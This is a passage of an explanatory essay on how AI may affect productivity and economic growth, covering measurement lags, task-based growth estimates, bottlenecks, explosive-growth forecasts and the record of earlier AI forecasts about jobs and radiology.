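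An invented firm has 100 employees, each of whom can make 10 units of goods a year. For simplicity, labour is its only measured input, and a year's work by all 100 employees counts as 1,000 units of input.

In the first year, everyone makes goods and the firm produces 1,000 units. In the second, ten employees switch from making goods to cleaning up records, redesigning procedures and training their colleagues to use AI. The firm produces 900 units for sale, but it also builds an asset that costs as much as 100 units of goods. In the third year, all 100 employees make goods again and, with the new procedures, produce 1,150 units. The asset is now an input too. If it loses 40% of its value a year and investors require a 10% return, using it costs 50 units.

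| Year | Measured output ÷ input | True output ÷ input |
|---|---|---|
| 1: before the change | 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1.00 | 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1.00 |
| 2: building the asset | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 0.90 | 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1.00 |
| 3: using the asset | 1,150 ÷ 1,000 = 1.15 | 1,150 ÷ 1,050 = 1.10 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the second year and then jumps by 28% in the third, while true productivity stays the same and then rises by about 10%. A journalist who looked at only one of those years might call the project a failure after the second or expect far too much from the next project after the third. If the firm kept investing at a steady pace, the error in measured growth would eventually disappear, because the missing output and missing inputs would balance.

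These errors can be large for a whole economy. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that, after counting hidden investment related to computers and software, US TFP was 15.9% higher than the official level at the end of 2017. An abstract of their 2018 working paper gives a difference of 11.3% at the end of 2004. The gap therefore widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period. US labour productivity growth slowed by much more than that after 2004, so hidden investment in computing can explain only a small part of the slowdown, even if there had been no such error before 2004.

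### When a delay becomes an excuse

Supporters of a technology can use the J-curve, like Amara's law, to explain away any disappointment. A failed technology and one in the early part of a J-curve can look the same in national statistics for years. In the 2018 working paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson list other explanations for weak growth despite impressive advances in AI, including that people are too optimistic about AI. Economists cannot tell which explanation is right from productivity figures alone.

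While they wait, researchers can check the J-curve's premise that firms are building something valuable. They could look for employees who, like the ten reassigned at the invented firm, spend their time on training, data and new procedures. The evidence could come from job advertisements, payroll records and surveys of working hours. If firms buy AI tools but almost nobody's duties change, there is little hidden investment and no reason to expect a delayed boom.

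Spending alone doesn't show that the firm made a useful investment, because the ten employees might have wasted their year, in which case the fall in productivity in the second year was a real loss. Researchers need to follow similar firms for several years to see whether those that reorganised earliest pull ahead first. If firms that started five years ago are doing no better than firms that started last year, defenders of the technology should become less confident in it rather than predict that the gains will come later.

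Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson look for hidden assets by comparing companies' market values with their recorded assets. If companies with an extra $1 million of computers are worth $3 million more, after adjusting for their other recorded assets, the computers themselves make up $1 million of the difference. The other $2 million may be the value of the software, skills and procedures that go with the computers, or the cost of installing such assets quickly.

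The method depends on investors valuing companies roughly correctly. If they are too enthusiastic about AI, as they were about railways and the internet, the method will count their enthusiasm as hidden investment. Market power can also raise a company's value without making anyone more productive. High share prices are therefore weak evidence that AI is not overhyped. Records of what employees do are better evidence, because they do not depend on anyone's expectations.

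### The case for faster diffusion of AI

Several causes of earlier delays are weaker for AI. Factories had to wait for cheap electricity from the grid, but most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection. A company can also switch to a better AI model by changing a subscription, without waiting for a building to wear out. The owner of the steam-driven factory had to compare $100 with $110 because new equipment was expensive. Old equipment is a much weaker reason to wait if the new system needs little equipment.

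Besides taking instructions in ordinary language, AI agents can help fit AI into a company, whereas an electric motor could not help anyone redesign a factory. An agent can write code that connects two databases, find duplicate records and draft a manual for staff. If agents did half of the preparation at the invented firm, five employees instead of ten would have to stop making goods, and measured output would fall to 950 units instead of 900. AI could therefore make the J-curve shallower and shorter.

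Stephen Messer, who founded the AI company Collective[i], predicts in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026) that AI will take five to eight years to show up clearly in productivity data, compared with about fifteen for computers. Counted from the release of ChatGPT, that means between late 2027 and late 2030, so readers will be able to check the forecast. Messer writes that companies in Collective[i]'s network see improvements within weeks, even when they choose the wrong people or approach. However, Messer has a business interest in the forecast, and companies that sign up for such a network are probably keener on AI than most.

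### The case that people and institutions set the pace

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may transform the economy, but expect this to take longer because they think people, organisations and institutions limit how fast it can happen. daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* summarises their later reply to critics, in which they distinguish instant access to AI tools from meaningful integration into people's work. Even if a hundred million people open a chatbot in the same week, each hospital or bank still has to work out how to use it.

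Safety is one limit. An agent may connect a diagnostic tool to a hospital's records in an afternoon, but doctors must wait five years to learn whether it improves patients' chances of surviving that long. Better models can help doctors choose what to test but can't shorten that wait, though sometimes an earlier measure, such as tumour size, is a good enough guide.

Liability can also delay productivity gains. An accountant who signs a company's accounts is responsible for them no matter who prepared them. If checking an AI system's work takes almost as long as doing it, the accountant gains little even when the system is usually right. The accounting firm could check less as it came to trust the system, but it would first need a record of the system's errors on its own clients' accounts, and its insurer and regulator might also have to agree to fewer checks.

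Companies also have to learn which tasks to hand over to AI agents, and much of what they need to know is not written down. For example, an agent could read every manual in a factory and still not know that the night shift ignores one of them. This is the closest parallel with electricity. Engineers knew the advantages of separate motors by 1901, but manufacturers were still defending group drive in 1926.

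*AI is Not Normal Technology* agrees that AI spreads slowly in fields where safety is critical, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate its impact. AI could spread slowly in hospitals and still change software or advertising very quickly, since mistakes there usually do little harm and are easy to reverse. Slow adoption also doesn't limit the eventual effect, as electricity showed when it raised productivity after a forty-year wait.

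The argument that AI will be adopted quickly is strongest for first use, which already needs little more than a web browser. It is less certain for reorganising work around AI, because agents reduce the technical part of that task and nobody yet knows how large that part is. An agent that finished the software instantly would shorten a twelve-month process redesign by only a quarter if the software took three months and testing, training and approval took nine, but by three quarters if the software took nine months.

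### Observations that would settle the dispute

Researchers could compare how long companies that adopted AI in different years took to reach a fixed level of intensive use, such as AI handling a fifth of working hours. If companies that started in 2024 take four years and similar companies that start in 2027 take one, better tools are removing the main obstacles. If the later group takes almost as long, the obstacles lie mostly in the companies themselves. Later adopters can copy earlier ones, though, so researchers would need to determine whether AI agents or other companies' experience saved the time.

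The timing of changes in regulated industries would also help show whether technology or institutions limit the use of AI. If hospitals use AI much more within months of a more reliable model's release, while laws, insurance and payment rules stay the same, the quality of the technology was limiting their use of it. If use barely changes until an insurer agrees to cover AI-assisted diagnosis, and then rises quickly with the same model, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the importance of institutions.

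A third comparison is how much companies spend on integration, including consultants, training and employees' time, for every dollar they spend on AI software. If agents can take over much of this work, that amount should fall within a few years for projects of similar difficulty. If it stays at, say, five dollars while the models get much better, people are still doing most of the work.

New companies can plan their procedures with AI in mind, as builders of new factories in the 1920s could plan for electricity. If reorganisation is the main difficulty, new companies should use AI more intensively than old ones in the same industry, and much of the productivity growth should come from new companies taking customers from old ones. If AI agents make reorganisation easy, old companies should catch up within a few years without being replaced.

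## From time saved on tasks to growth of the whole economy

If AI lets lawyers draft contracts in half the time, the effect on national output depends partly on how much of the economy consists of drafting contracts. Since 2024, economists have used a short formula to turn savings on single tasks into an estimate for the whole economy. Their estimates range from less than 0.1 to more than 2 percentage points of productivity growth a year, almost entirely because they use different inputs.

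### The task formula

The formula multiplies four numbers:

TFP gain = E × P × C × L

- E is the share of GDP that comes from tasks exposed to AI, meaning that AI could in principle do them or speed them up.
- P is the share of those tasks for which firms will find AI profitable by the end of the period.
- C is the average saving in labour costs on a task done with AI.
- L is labour's share of the cost of those tasks.

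*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. By its estimates, in an economy that produces $1,000 a year, tasks exposed to AI would account for $200 (20%), and firms would find AI profitable for $46 of that (23%). Labour makes up $24.61 of the $46 (53.5%), and AI would save 27% of that labour, or $6.64. The economy could then produce the same $1,000 with 0.66% less labour and capital, so TFP would be about 0.66% higher after ten years. This would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

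The formula rests on Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978. When a task becomes cheaper, TFP for the whole economy rises by the fall in cost multiplied by the task's share of total spending. If a task accounts for 2% of spending and its cost falls by 10%, TFP rises by about 0.2%. For many tasks at once, economists add up the contributions:

TFP gain ≈ Σ sᵢ × cᵢ

Here sᵢ is the share of spending on task i and cᵢ is the fall in its cost. In the four-part version, E × P is the combined share of the tasks done with AI, and C × L is the average fall in their cost. The theorem assumes the economy already uses its resources efficiently, and it is accurate only when the savings are small.

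### How moderate differences produce a tenfold gap

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068. The result is a gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from MIT Stone Center, shows that their four inputs are 3.0, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times his. Changing only the exposed share would have raised Acemoglu's ten-year gain to 2%, and changing only the profitable share would have raised it to 1.4%.

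Acemoglu's 20% exposure figure comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged task by task whether language models could greatly reduce the time needed. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that this study did not measure shares of GDP. An exposed job usually includes some work that AI cannot do, so 60% is probably higher than the share of tasks that people judged to be exposed in 2023.

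Both papers based their estimates of profitability on research by Maja Svanberg and colleagues into computer vision, software that interprets images. US firms would have found it worth using for 23% of the exposed tasks at the costs of the time. Acemoglu used that figure for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would keep falling by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% after ten years. Their assumption is more convincing, because a constant share implies that AI will get no cheaper. But evidence about computer vision is a poor guide to language models, which firms can often use without building their own system.

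The savings per task come from a few trials. Acemoglu averaged a 40% gain in professional writing and a 14% gain in customer service. He left out a trial that found a 56% gain in programming because it tested one narrowly defined task. Aghion and Bunel included the programming trial and used 25% for customer service, because the gain had grown to about that level after a few months.

Aghion and Bunel got 0.07 points a year when they combined the lowest values they considered reasonable, and 1.24 when they combined the highest. They also made an estimate from history. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 points in Europe when electricity spread and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom, so they suggest that AI could add 0.8 to 1.3 points. This estimate assumes that electricity and computers caused the whole increase in those years, but electric motors probably explain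 less than half of the rise in productivity growth in American factories in the 1920s.

Filippucci, Gal and Schief also start from Acemoglu's method and estimate 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, which is closer to Aghion and Bunel's estimate than to Acemoglu's. Their abstract appears in the Japanese blog post *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025).

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula for the six years from 2024 to 2030. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. It presents three scenarios, but the economists do not regard them as predictions and attach no probabilities to them.

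| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving per task | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
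| Gain per year (percentage points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

The inputs do not match exactly. For the scenarios, the second row is the share of work that people or firms actually do with AI, not the share for which using AI would be profitable. The savings are on a logarithmic scale and are equal to cost cuts of 26%, 36% and 55%. Multiplying the four inputs for the extreme scenario gives 14.4%, slightly more than the full model's 13.4%. The simple formula becomes less accurate as savings grow, which explains the difference.

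GDP rises by much more than TFP in these scenarios, and by 2030 it is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would have been without AI. When AI takes over a worker's task, the firm needs computers and data centres to do the task, and this extra capital raises output without raising TFP. The GDP figures therefore depend on how quickly investors supply the capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors will supply more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, arguing that global markets finance computing equipment and that companies can build it in a year or two.

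### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only savings on work the economy already does. Someone who had used it to assess the internet in 1995 would have counted cheaper mail and catalogues but not online video or search engines. Leaving out new products and new kinds of work makes the estimate too low. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises Acemoglu for dismissing both this source of growth and faster research. Acemoglu would reply that some new products, such as manipulative advertising, can raise GDP while making people worse off.

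AI may also learn to do tasks it couldn't do when researchers estimated exposure, which would again make the results too low. People rated tasks in 2023 against models far weaker than today's. Even the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues include AI only in office and professional work, with no rapid progress in robotics.

A formula with one fixed saving per task also misses most of the gain that comes after a firm adopts AI. In a 2026 paper, the economists Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm tends to switch from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve much faster than people. If a task costs $100 either way today and the machine gets 10% cheaper every year, the task will cost about $35 after ten years.

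Supervision costs, however, lower the estimate. Storm (2026) argues in *Russell's Teapot* that AI creates new work for people, who must monitor it, correct its errors and repair poor code. If AI cut a task's labour costs by 27% but colleagues' corrections added back 10% of the original cost, the net saving would be 17%, and Acemoglu's estimate would fall from 0.66% to 0.42%. The trials include the time workers spent checking their own output, but not always the time other people spent on mistakes discovered later.

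Storm's argument about costs is stronger than the same paper's evidence about what AI cannot do. Storm cites the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, on which the best AI system completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. But by November 2026, Anthropic had reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The estimated time savings may also be too high. Acemoglu notes that the trials tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Diagnosing a patient with several illnesses is harder for AI to learn, because the right answer depends on many details and may never become clear.

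Weak competition could reduce the gains too. Aghion and Bunel argue that large technology companies first raised US productivity growth and later held it back by discouraging new firms from entering their markets. These companies already dominate the supply of data and computing power for AI.

Changes in quality can make the estimate too low or too high. If an AI tool helps a radiologist find more tumours at the same cost, the formula shows no gain. If a company replaces good customer service with a cheap chatbot that annoys its customers, the formula counts the money saved but not the drop in quality.

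Overall, these omissions probably make Acemoglu's estimate too low. Doubling the share of exposed tasks would double the result, and AI has improved enough since 2023 to make that plausible. Supervision costs would have to use up half of the savings to cancel out that increase.

### Bottlenecks

A surveyor spends ten hours on a report about a house, five visiting the property and five writing. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, it takes half an hour and the whole job takes 5.5 hours, 45% less than before. Even if the writing took no time, the job would still take five hours because the site visit would be no shorter.

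The same calculation works for any process in which people do one step after another. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the new time as a fraction of the old one is:

(1 − p) + p / s

With p = 0.5, raising s from 10 to 1,000 reduces the time only from 55% to just over 50%. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 with s still at 10 reduces it from 55% to 19%. So once AI is fast, covering more steps saves much more time than further speed does. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to meet clients, wait for reviews and appear in court on the scheduled dates.

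An economy is more flexible than a surveyor's report, because people can buy more of whatever has become cheap. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero, people need everything in fixed proportions, as in the surveyor's case. Korinek and colleagues assume 0.5. If tasks that make up half of an economy's costs become ten times cheaper, and labour is the only input, output per worker rises by 82% with fixed proportions and by 131% at an elasticity of 0.5. If those tasks became free, the increases would be 100% and 300%.

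### The Baumol effect

When a sector becomes much more productive, its prices fall, and people often spend a smaller share of their income on it. Economists call this the Baumol effect. In the classic example, farmers produce far more per hour than they did a century ago, but the amount most families eat hasn't grown nearly as much, so farming has shrunk as a share of the economy.

This can slow national growth even if no sector slows down. If productivity grows by 20% a year in software and 1% a year in personal care, and people spend half their money on each, average growth is 10.5%. When software has fallen to 10% of spending, average growth is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%. At an elasticity of 0.5, that fall in share takes about 25 years.

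In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this idea to AI. They suggest that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential but hard to improve. Computers illustrate this. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones as saying that a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet US growth stayed at about 2% a year, far less than someone who knew only about the computing power would have predicted.

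The Baumol effect depends on people not switching their spending towards the cheap products. If the elasticity is above one, they buy so much more of them that the fast-growing sector takes up a larger share of spending, and growth accelerates. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates both below and above one. An elasticity estimated from past technologies may be too low for AI, which could create close substitutes for things people now buy from each other, such as private lessons.

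Economists also disagree about whether any tasks will stay hard to automate. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu, who expects workers to move into jobs where AI helps little, such as health care and skilled trades, with Anton Korinek, who thinks tasks range continuously from easy to hard. If Korinek is right, every improvement in AI removes some of the remaining bottlenecks, and the last few become extremely valuable to automate. In the surveyor's case, once AI does the writing in no time, the site visit accounts for all the time the job takes.

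Jones and Tonetti studied how automation affected past growth and used the results to project its future effects. They found that almost all past productivity growth came from machines taking over tasks and then improving. They dated the automation of each task by asking ChatGPT to research it, a method they call heroic, so the dates need checking against historical records. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* reports that, in their projection, AI raises output by only about 4% by 2040 because people still do the tasks that improve slowly.

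That essay objects that their model treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so the model cannot show what happens if AI improves itself, and that they based it on more than 40 years of data, although the most relevant evidence about AI comes from the last few years. Both are reasonable objections to using the 4% as a forecast, but they do not affect the point about bottlenecks, which applies to any technology that speeds up only part of the work.

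### Machines that build machines and do research

In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek describe a two-part case for much faster growth. AI could let capital "self-replicate", by doing the work needed to produce more machines, and "self-improve", by doing research.

If machines could do all the work, a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth, but the economy could still grow only as fast as it built machines. Korinek and colleagues put US capital at 3.5 times annual GDP and assume that 5% of it wears out every year. Investing a quarter of GDP each year then adds about 7% to the capital stock, which leaves growth of only 2% once worn-out capital is replaced. To grow by 15% a year while investing the same share of GDP, each dollar of capital would have to produce 80 cents of output a year instead of 29.

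AI equipment might at first produce enough to support double-digit growth. A $30,000 server that does office work worth $24,000 a year would be productive enough, though chips wear out faster than buildings. But as more servers compete for the same work, the price of that work will fall and each server will earn less. Self-replication therefore leads to double-digit growth only if people keep finding valuable new work for machines, or if the machines quickly become better and cheaper.

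In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) assessed whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. Growth in the richest countries has been steady for 150 years, but over the past 10,000 years world growth has accelerated greatly. A common explanation is that more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop stopped when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restart it, because a richer economy can build more AI systems that do research.

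Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Korinek and colleagues calculate from earlier research that a permanent 1% increase in research effort raises the stock of ideas by only about 0.35% in the long run. For growth to keep accelerating, each 1% increase in ideas would have to raise research effort by more than about 2.9% (1 ÷ 0.35).

If research receives a fixed share of GDP and ideas raise GDP one for one, each round of improvement is smaller than the last. An initial 1% improvement leads to another of 0.35%, then one of 0.12%, for a total of about 1.5%. But if each 1% improvement in AI methods let the same chips do 3% more research, each round would be larger than the last. That is more plausible within AI research, where a better algorithm makes every existing chip more useful, than in agriculture or construction.

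In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, research effort is about 32% higher by 2030, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher because ideas take decades to accumulate. They call this a lower bound, since their model omits any effect of research on AI itself. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the extreme scenario as probably driven by self-improving AI. However, the economists assumed the scenario's large savings per task. The scenario therefore shows how self-improvement could affect the economy if it produced savings that large, but is not evidence that it will.

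Physical work is also a bottleneck in research. AI can suggest millions of new materials, but someone still has to make and test them. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports estimates by Ben Jones and co-authors of what would happen if AI did all the non-physical research work. Output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. If the steps of research have to be done in fixed proportions, those limits would imply that physical work makes up about 7% of research in computer science and a quarter to a third in chemistry and biology.

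### Forecasts of double-digit growth

Several people in the AI industry expect growth far above the estimates from the task formula. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists some of their statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

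Moll and Imas read Douglas's advice as growth of 100% a year. The advice could also mean two or three doublings over the decade, or about 15% or 23% a year. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both said "could", so their statements are closer to scenarios than to forecasts.

Some formal models also predict explosive growth very early. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* discusses GATE, the research group's own model, which gives growth of 23% in 2027 under its default settings. Making the bottlenecks much stricter usually didn't prevent the acceleration. Epoch AI considered 23% extremely unlikely and added options for obstacles the model had left out, such as investors' uncertainty about whether AI will pay off. The result is mainly useful as a warning that a model can include bottlenecks and still predict rapid growth far too early.

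Moll and Imas accept that AI is improving explosively and that standard growth theory permits double-digit growth. But they consider 4% to 5% a year a much more reasonable baseline than that for the next 10 to 15 years. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. Their baseline is at least twice the recent growth rate and well above the 2.5% that economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected for 2030.

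They recommend asking how rich a country will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate.

| Annual growth | Size of the economy after 15 years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times as large |
| 4.7% | Twice as large |
| 10% | 4.2 times as large |
| 16.6% | 10 times as large |
| 30% | 51 times as large |

This helps people notice when they have named a growth rate without considering what it implies. It cannot show that a high rate is impossible, because people's sense of what is plausible comes from a period of slow growth.

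### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on what AI automates, enough buyers and investment, no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy economic value, and explosive technical progress from automated research. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17%. But they are not independent, because AI that could automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere, so the chance of all five would be higher.

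The two sides disagree most directly about the speed of automation. Charles Jones has listed tasks that may stay out of reach for decades, including rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The argument extrapolates from measurements by the research organisation METR, which show AI completing longer and longer tasks, and assumes that the trend will extend to physical work. This assumption is the weakest step, because the tasks METR measured are done on a computer. Rewiring a building would also take a robot with reliable hands, and each robot would have to be manufactured.

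The assumption about continued spending is disputed because of the Baumol effect. If people still want human teachers, nurses and performers, and scarce land and materials still limit production, spending will shift towards things AI has not made cheaper. Optimists can reply that people used to say they preferred human service, but then used cash machines and online shops. Surveys cannot settle this, because people do not yet know what the AI alternatives will be like or how much they will cost.

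Demand could also fall short if AI displaces workers faster than they find new jobs. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches nearly 12% by 2030, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out how such job losses would affect spending. That makes their 32% GDP gain less certain, although government payments to people who lose their jobs could support demand. A severe cyberattack could cause a recession, but it would probably delay a boom rather than prevent it.

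AI's effect on growth through research depends on whether better AI raises research effort enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and whether the gains spread beyond software. Fast progress in AI research alone would not make the whole economy grow by 15% a year. The new systems would also have to reduce the cost of things that make up a large part of spending, such as housing, health care and energy.

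Even people who agree on the evidence may start from different beliefs. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests this as a reason technologists and economists remain far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady growth in rich countries will need very strong evidence to expect 15% growth, more than someone who starts from 10,000 years of acceleration. The shorter record is the better guide to the next decade because it comes from modern economies, but it contains no case in which machines could do most research.

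Some of the disputants have bet on the outcome. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms that Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho agreed in August with William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above a previous peak that is at least a year old. Using the previous peak excludes a rebound from a recession, and only humans count as people. Moll's side staked $240,000 against $60,000, so MacAskill's side comes out ahead on average if its chance of winning is above 20%. MacAskill's side can therefore take the bet even if they think they will probably lose. Moll's side would still win if growth reached 10% a year, which would astonish most economists.

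## Earlier forecasts about AI that proved too high or too low

The bet on explosive growth runs until 2033, but the deadlines of many older AI forecasts have passed or are close. Some of those forecasts were far too high and others far too low, and one famous paper contained errors of both kinds.

### Expert systems and the AI winters

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In 1965, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985, computers could do only a small part of that work.

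These forecasts overestimated what AI would be able to do. Early programs searched through possible moves or steps, and the number of possibilities grew so quickly with the size of the problem that methods that solved small puzzles were useless on large ones. Governments cut funding in the 1970s, and the first AI winter began.

Expert systems revived AI funding in the 1980s. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check that customers' computer orders included the right parts, and reported that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers. Its targets included 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second, and translation with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy. By 1992 the project's machines had reached the lower end of the speed range, but they could not translate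 nearly that well. Few companies wanted the machines, because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap.

XCON, an expert system that configured computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, worked well, but its success did not lead to wide adoption of expert systems. By the late 1980s it had more than 6,000 rules, and engineers had to change about half of them every year as the company's products changed. Other firms first had to get their specialists to express what they knew as rules, which was often harder than writing the software. Forecasts that extrapolated from XCON to the whole economy overestimated how much work follows such clear rules. In 2026, rule-based programs survive in niches such as tax software.

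### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of US workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. It described these occupations as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which implies a date between 2023 and 2033.

Frey and Osborne began with a workshop at Oxford, where machine-learning researchers helped them label 70 occupations. They gave an occupation a 1 if computers could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They then fitted a statistical model relating these labels to nine ratings of each occupation, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for all 702 occupations in the study. They counted a probability of 70% or more as high risk. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline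 number*, calculate that a cut-off of 50% would have put 64% of workers at high risk, and a cut-off of 90% only 31%.

The 47% measures exposure to automation. Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, and they left out future wages, regulation and public resistance. But they also wrote that computers were likely to replace most transport and logistics workers and the bulk of office support staff, and that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline, so people had some reason to take the paper as a forecast of job losses. Still, ITIF's *Oops* (2022) goes further than the paper by describing the 47% as jobs that technology would likely eliminate within 20 years.

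Other people did forecast job losses outright. American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* reports that Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist, repeatedly said robots would probably take about half of all jobs within a decade, and that Vivek Wadhwa put it closer to 80% or 90%. Lee was saying this in 2017, so his deadline is a year away, and nothing on that scale has happened. The BCG Henderson Institute notes that the United States had 17 million more jobs a decade after Frey and Osborne's paper. That rules out mass unemployment, but growth in some occupations could have offset large losses in others.

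Coelli and Borland found that US employment in the occupations Frey and Osborne rated at high risk of automation grew by about 7.4% between 2013 and 2018, compared with 10.9% in other occupations, a difference that could be due to chance. Frey and Osborne's full set of probabilities predicted growth better than this two-way split, but added little once Coelli and Borland controlled for how routine each occupation was. Routine office and sales jobs grew by only about 1%. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* covered a longer period and more countries, and found that employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones.

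*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared employment in 70 US occupations between 2019 and 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in low-risk ones. These averages give every occupation equal weight, regardless of size. Employment of fashion and other models, rated 98% likely to be automated, grew by 131%. Without them, the average decline in the high-risk group would have been about 6%. The sample is also unrepresentative, because it comes from lists of the jobs where Microsoft's AI assistant is most and least useful. The risk ranking seems to have given some indication of which jobs would grow slowly, but the estimate that 47% of jobs were at high risk was no guide to how many would disappear.

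The forecast was partly wrong about what machines could do. The workshop labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their work includes interviewing staff and interpreting a company's results. Coelli and Borland also object that the researchers had to assume plenty of data was available, when collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. The forecast was also wrong about how capability would lead to job losses, since employers can keep people in a job long after a machine could do most of its tasks.

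Frey and Osborne underestimated computers in other occupations. They thought computers were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the following decades, and gave writers a 3.8% chance of automation and mathematicians 4.7%. Language models now write fluently and prove theorems. Employers have not replaced writers and mathematicians with computers, so the low probabilities may still be right about jobs, but the ​assumption that computers would struggle with creative work has proved wrong.

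### Hinton's advice about radiologists

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or by 2021. In The New Republic's version of the quote, he added, "It might be 10 years", which would extend the deadline to 2026.

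*A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active US radiologists has instead grown by about 10% in ten years, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that Hinton has since called his 2016 remarks too broad and said they were only about analysing images.

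Hinton was partly right about image analysis. In 2017 the model CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models detect only one condition on one type of scan, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply their training data.

Earlier software had already shown that good performance in testing doesn't guarantee a benefit to patients. US regulators approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, and by 2010 clinics used it on about 74% of mammograms. Yet a study of 43 clinics found that those using it did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers.

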